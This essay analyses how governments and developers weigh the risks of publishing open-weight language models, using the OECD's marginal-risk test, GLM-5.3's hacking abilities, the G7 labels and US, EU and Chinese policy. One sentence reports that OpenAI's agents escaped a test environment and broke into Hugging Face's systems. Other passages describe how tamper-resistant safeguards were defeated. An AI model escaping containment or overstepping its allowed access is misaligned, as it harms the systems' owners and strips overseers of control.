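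Other researchers try to train models so that their safeguards survive later changes to the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues reported success with one such method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). But Qi and colleagues re-examined that method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to the tests defeated both. Safeguards that pass their developers' tests may therefore still fail against other attacks.

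Developers can also test a model's worst-case risks before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues describe training GPT-OSS to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before OpenAI published it. The resulting model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to publish GPT-OSS. Such a test gives developers a chance to hold back a dangerous model, though it doesn't make the model safer.

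### What marginal risk means

OpenAI's comparison with existing models is an example of the approach the OECD recommends. Marginal risk is the extra risk that a release causes:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it does not

Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks next year without a certain model and 110 with it. The model's marginal risk is ten attacks, even if criminals use it in 40 of the 110, because they would have carried out 30 of those 40 anyway with other tools. Marginal benefit works the same way. A hospital gains little from a new model if an older one would give it equally good results with equal privacy.

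The OECD takes the idea partly from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They set out six steps for assessing a risk, which are easier to follow with GLM-5.3 as the example:

1. **Identify the threat.** Say who might misuse the model and how. Here, criminals might use GLM-5.3 to write exploits and break into company networks.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Criminals already buy exploits, scan for weak systems and use other AI models.
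3. **Consider existing defences.** Companies repair software, monitor their networks and use AI to look for flaws before attackers do.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The tests show that GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits than earlier open-weight models. There is little public evidence so far that this has led to more attacks.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. But jyn argues that finding and fixing flaws is now the easier part, and that getting the fixes onto everyone's machines is harder.
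6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For example, an assessor might assume that results on undefended test networks carry over to real ones.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research, they found it too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The studies often measured what a model could do but not what people could already do without it. This gap in the evidence does not mean that the risk was low.

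### The answer depends on the baseline

The second step is the hardest, because the "existing risk" depends on what the assessor compares the model with. The OECD mentions closed models and existing technology, including search engines, but doesn't say which comparison should be decisive, and the choice makes a large difference for GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 adds a lot compared with a search engine because it can write new exploits. Someone using a search engine must find the right known exploit and adapt it.

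Most of the risk that GLM-5.3 adds over closed models comes from its weaker safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview had about the same success at building exploits, but Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Generally available closed models can also be hard to misuse. SaferAI, for example, could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. GLM-5.3 therefore adds little for someone with approved access to a strong closed model, but much more for a criminal without it.

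But closed models carry risks too. Some weeks before the argument over GLM-5.3, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A third comparison is with other open-weight models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released a month before GLM-5.3, was well below the best closed models at hacking. The most serious outcome in its 41 exploit-writing tasks was running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3 was thus a step up from the open-weight models available at the time. But if another company would have published an equally capable model two months later, Z.ai's decision added only two months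 of exposure.

The benefits also depend on what tools people already have. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those defenders gained less from GLM-5.3 than a small security team that Anthropic had not invited did.

The OECD sensibly advises decision-makers to ask whether they could get the same benefits without publishing the weights, or publish the weights and reduce the risks another way. Z.ai planned to offer its most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. This restriction could work only if the published weights lacked those functions and users could not easily restore them.

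### The "boiling frog" problem

The OECD raises one objection to marginal analysis itself. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so people may accept a series of small increases in risk that they would have rejected all at once. The OECD calls this the "boiling frog" effect.

Suppose a government allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk already present. If eight developers in turn each add the full 10%, every release is allowed, but the total risk rises to 1.1⁸, or about 2.1 times its starting level.

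Now that GLM-5.3's weights are public, releasing another open-weight model with the same abilities would seem to add almost no risk. That would be a fair assessment of the second release, since withholding it would not remove GLM-5.3. But it would not show whether the total risk had become too high.

A government could instead compare every model with a fixed date, such as the start of 2026. This would show the cumulative increase in risk, but the government would then blame the latest developer for risks that earlier ones had created, and might block a model whose release would make little difference. A government needs to ask both how much risk a release would add and how much total risk is acceptable.

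The OECD responds that marginal analysis should form only one part of a "more holistic and adaptive risk framework", but it does not describe that framework. It sets no limit on total risk, gives no procedure for measuring it, and does not say who should decide when developers and governments disagree. A developer could apply all of the OECD's advice to GLM-5.3 and still justify either publishing the weights or keeping them private.

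## Where does the primer stand in the debate over governing open weights?

Others in the debate have taken firmer positions than the OECD. Some favour open release unless there is good evidence of harm. Some want developers to withhold models above a certain level of danger, as Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023. Still others would release models in stages, first to vetted users and then more widely if no serious problems appear.

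The OECD endorses none of these positions. It proposes no rule for governments and leaves the decision to developers and "other relevant stakeholders". Its marginal test is compatible with all three positions, because people who use the same test can still disagree about how much added risk to accept and what to do when nobody knows how large it is.

### The NTIA's 2024 report

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had already used marginal risk to assess powerful open-weight models in a July 2024 report ordered by President Biden. On that basis, the agency advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights at that time, but to collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

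The NTIA was more exact than the OECD about what counts as marginal. A risk had to be greater:

- with public weights than with private ones;
- than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models;
- than the risk from models whose weights are already public.

GLM-5.3 probably met all three conditions when Z.ai released it, but an equally capable model released a month later would have failed the third. The NTIA warned that failing that condition would not make the second release wise, because governments should manage the risks of both.

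Most people who commented on the NTIA's plans accepted the marginal-risk test. The software company Databricks used it to argue that developers should be free to publish even the most advanced models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats, also thought it important to consider marginal risk.

The NTIA saw a serious problem with the evidence, however. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a government should have restricted a model may come only after its release. OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS show that a developer can produce some evidence earlier, but a government would depend on the developer to run such tests and share the results.

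### Proof of safety before release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer. They would allow developers to publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. The three work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and finished their report two weeks before the OECD published its primer.

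Under a proposal by Özcan and colleagues, government AI safety institutes would develop danger thresholds and testing methods. Developers could publish most models as they do now. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, approved researchers could download it under security rules, much as they can get health data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish.

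Özcan and colleagues argue that letting each developer decide whether to release weights produces inconsistent results. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that later scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks did not measure the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

The primer differs most clearly from the NTIA's approach when the evidence is weak. The 2026 trial with laboratory beginners, for example, could not show whether language models helped them. Given that result, an official who needs evidence of added risk before restricting a model would allow its release, while one who needs evidence of safety before allowing release would not. The OECD does not say which standard is right.

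Staged release also has practical weaknesses. Someone may leak the weights, as happened with the first LLaMA model. A sandbox would reduce that danger, but researchers could do less with the model. In 2024, Qi and colleagues defeated the tamper-resistance method that Özcan and colleagues later called a promising safeguard. A strict rule in one country would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a similar model, so Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes to cooperate internationally.

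### The G7's four labels

Intergovernmental work after the primer concentrated on benefits and vocabulary. On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers adopted a non-binding "Vision on AI Openness", which cites the OECD's paper on benefits, a paper that left out risks. The ministers mentioned security vulnerabilities, supply-chain risks and "dual-use concerns", meaning that the same model can serve harmless and harmful purposes, but they left it to future work to scope the risks.

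The primer describes that future work as covering AI "that is not fully open". That limit is odd because someone who wants to misuse a fully open model also has its weights, along with its training code and data.

The Vision's main contribution is a set of four labels. Open Source Initiative staff helped draft the text over three months and took part in the negotiations (Open Source Initiative, 2026).

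| Label | What the developer releases free of charge |
|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, and all training data, under an open-source licence |
| Open Source AI | The same, except that the developer may describe data it legally or technically cannot share |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence |
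| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts their use |

The second label broadly follows the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. But the ministers accept missing training data only where sharing it is impossible, and they require a description of only the missing data.

The licence now separates models that the OECD had put in one class. DeepSeek-R1, which has an MIT licence, would be Open Weights AI, while Llama 2, which has a restrictive licence, would be Weights Available AI. A company that sees the Weights Available label knows it must check the licence for forbidden uses, which the label does not list.

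The new labels could also cause confusion. Llama 2 is "open-weight" in the OECD's sense but not "Open Weights AI" in the G7's, so the OECD's estimate that 55% of models on sale were open-weight does not give the share of Open Weights AI. The OECD's broader term is still better for studying misuse, where licences matter little.

### The EU's AI Act

In the European Union, a model's licence also affects its developer's legal duties. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. R1's licence would fit this exemption, while Llama 2's probably would not.

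The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code from July 2025 helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because developers can't easily monitor published models.

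The computing threshold does not depend on what other models are available. This avoids the "boiling frog" problem, since earlier releases do not exempt later ones. But the threshold can also impose duties on a model that adds little risk, and it might miss a smaller model trained to be good at hacking. Assessing marginal risk could help the Commission decide which smaller models to designate.

### The United States and Chinese models

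The US government both promotes open-weight models and considers restricting them. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has an initiative to promote them, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government could sanction Chinese developers that steal American intellectual property. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a Trump administration framework as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

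In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen compared these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which many small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE.

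Some US companies already use Chinese models extensively. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

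But neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that user data will be sent to China. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer cuts off support. The comparison with Huawei is more convincing for future models, because developers can change the licence or stop publishing. The committees say some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Models with such licences would be Weights Available AI under the G7's definitions.

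The committees also warn about cyberattacks, citing public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. A reported case of real harm is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, but this one does not show whether the attacker would have failed with another model.

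According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the chairmen's 12 recommendations include building American open-weight models, listing the AI models inside products, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Under the marginal test, a bar could address only some of the committees' worries. It could protect agencies from a model with hidden flaws or biases, which the committees say ordinary tests may miss. But it would do almost nothing about criminals, who can download the same weights regardless of what federal contractors use.

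### The dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic

American companies disagree about the risks of Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI have warned about the models, and one OpenAI executive predicted a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by them, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the models "excellent" and said American companies should be free to use them. He has also argued that restricting open models could leave America more vulnerable (Morris, 2026).

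In July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from a group of American technology companies. The companies argued that open weights increase competition, cut costs and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Nvidia has a financial interest in open weights, since people who run open models need chips, and Anthropic has a financial interest on the other side.

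Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called "open source" a "red herring" a year earlier, arguing that large language models are fundamentally opaque (Fortune, 2025). The OECD avoids the term "open-source AI" for a similar reason. But many of the benefits the OECD lists, such as keeping patients' data private, do not require understanding the weights.

Anthropic and Nvidia are closer on policy than this exchange suggests, since both oppose blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Huang's argument is strongest against restricting the use of published models, because restrictions would burden law-abiding companies, including those defending their networks, without changing attackers' access. It is weaker against delaying the release of a more dangerous model, because attackers don't have it yet.

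### China's mix of openness and control

In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping said China must "encourage open source and openness". He also called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

Webster thinks the Chinese government has tolerated open releases because they bring Chinese companies attention, investment and possible customers for their cloud services. Open releases also let foreigners run Chinese models on their own hardware, which helps companies that have too few chips to serve everyone. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state monitors online platforms closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely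 to change it. Some of these considerations, such as national influence, fall outside the OECD's lists of benefits and risks.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. The draft would exempt both technology that is already public and access through APIs, websites and apps.

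The United States had treated access to a hosted model very differently. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

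No government could do that to GLM-5.3. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right "chokepoints". One obvious chokepoint is before publication, when a government can still prevent the release. If the Chinese draft requires a licence for new open-weight models that contain restricted technology, Beijing could refuse to grant it.

### Would an American ban work?

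The marginal test is most useful for judging a ban. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is Chinese, so banning American developers from publishing weaker models would take little away from attackers. That would change if an American company were about to publish a model much more dangerous than any existing open-weight one.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that a ban would make matters worse by leaving the world to rely on less safe Chinese models. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. He also thinks China would be more likely to agree to common rules if both countries had advanced open-weight models for those rules to limit.

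His plan could give companies such as Airbnb a good alternative to Qwen. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The plan also depends on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, which researchers have so far struggled to build.

An American ban or licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Comparing the risks of two models cannot settle whether weights are speech.

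### Open weights and national independence

Restrictions on open weights would affect many governments that are trying to build their own AI. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them involve large language models. Forty of those disclose how they build their models, and 23 of those 40 use an existing open-weight model for at least part of their work.

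The Centre for Future Generations warns that if European countries adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically, they will only replace one dependency with another. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what China's draft controls mean for such countries. It sees the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's policy.

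A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the Chinese or US government decides. But the model will fall behind if new releases stop, and most countries cannot afford to train a replacement. The OECD's marginal test can compare what a country gains from today's open-weight model with what it would get from a closed service, but it does not help the country judge whether a foreign company will still be publishing weights in two years.
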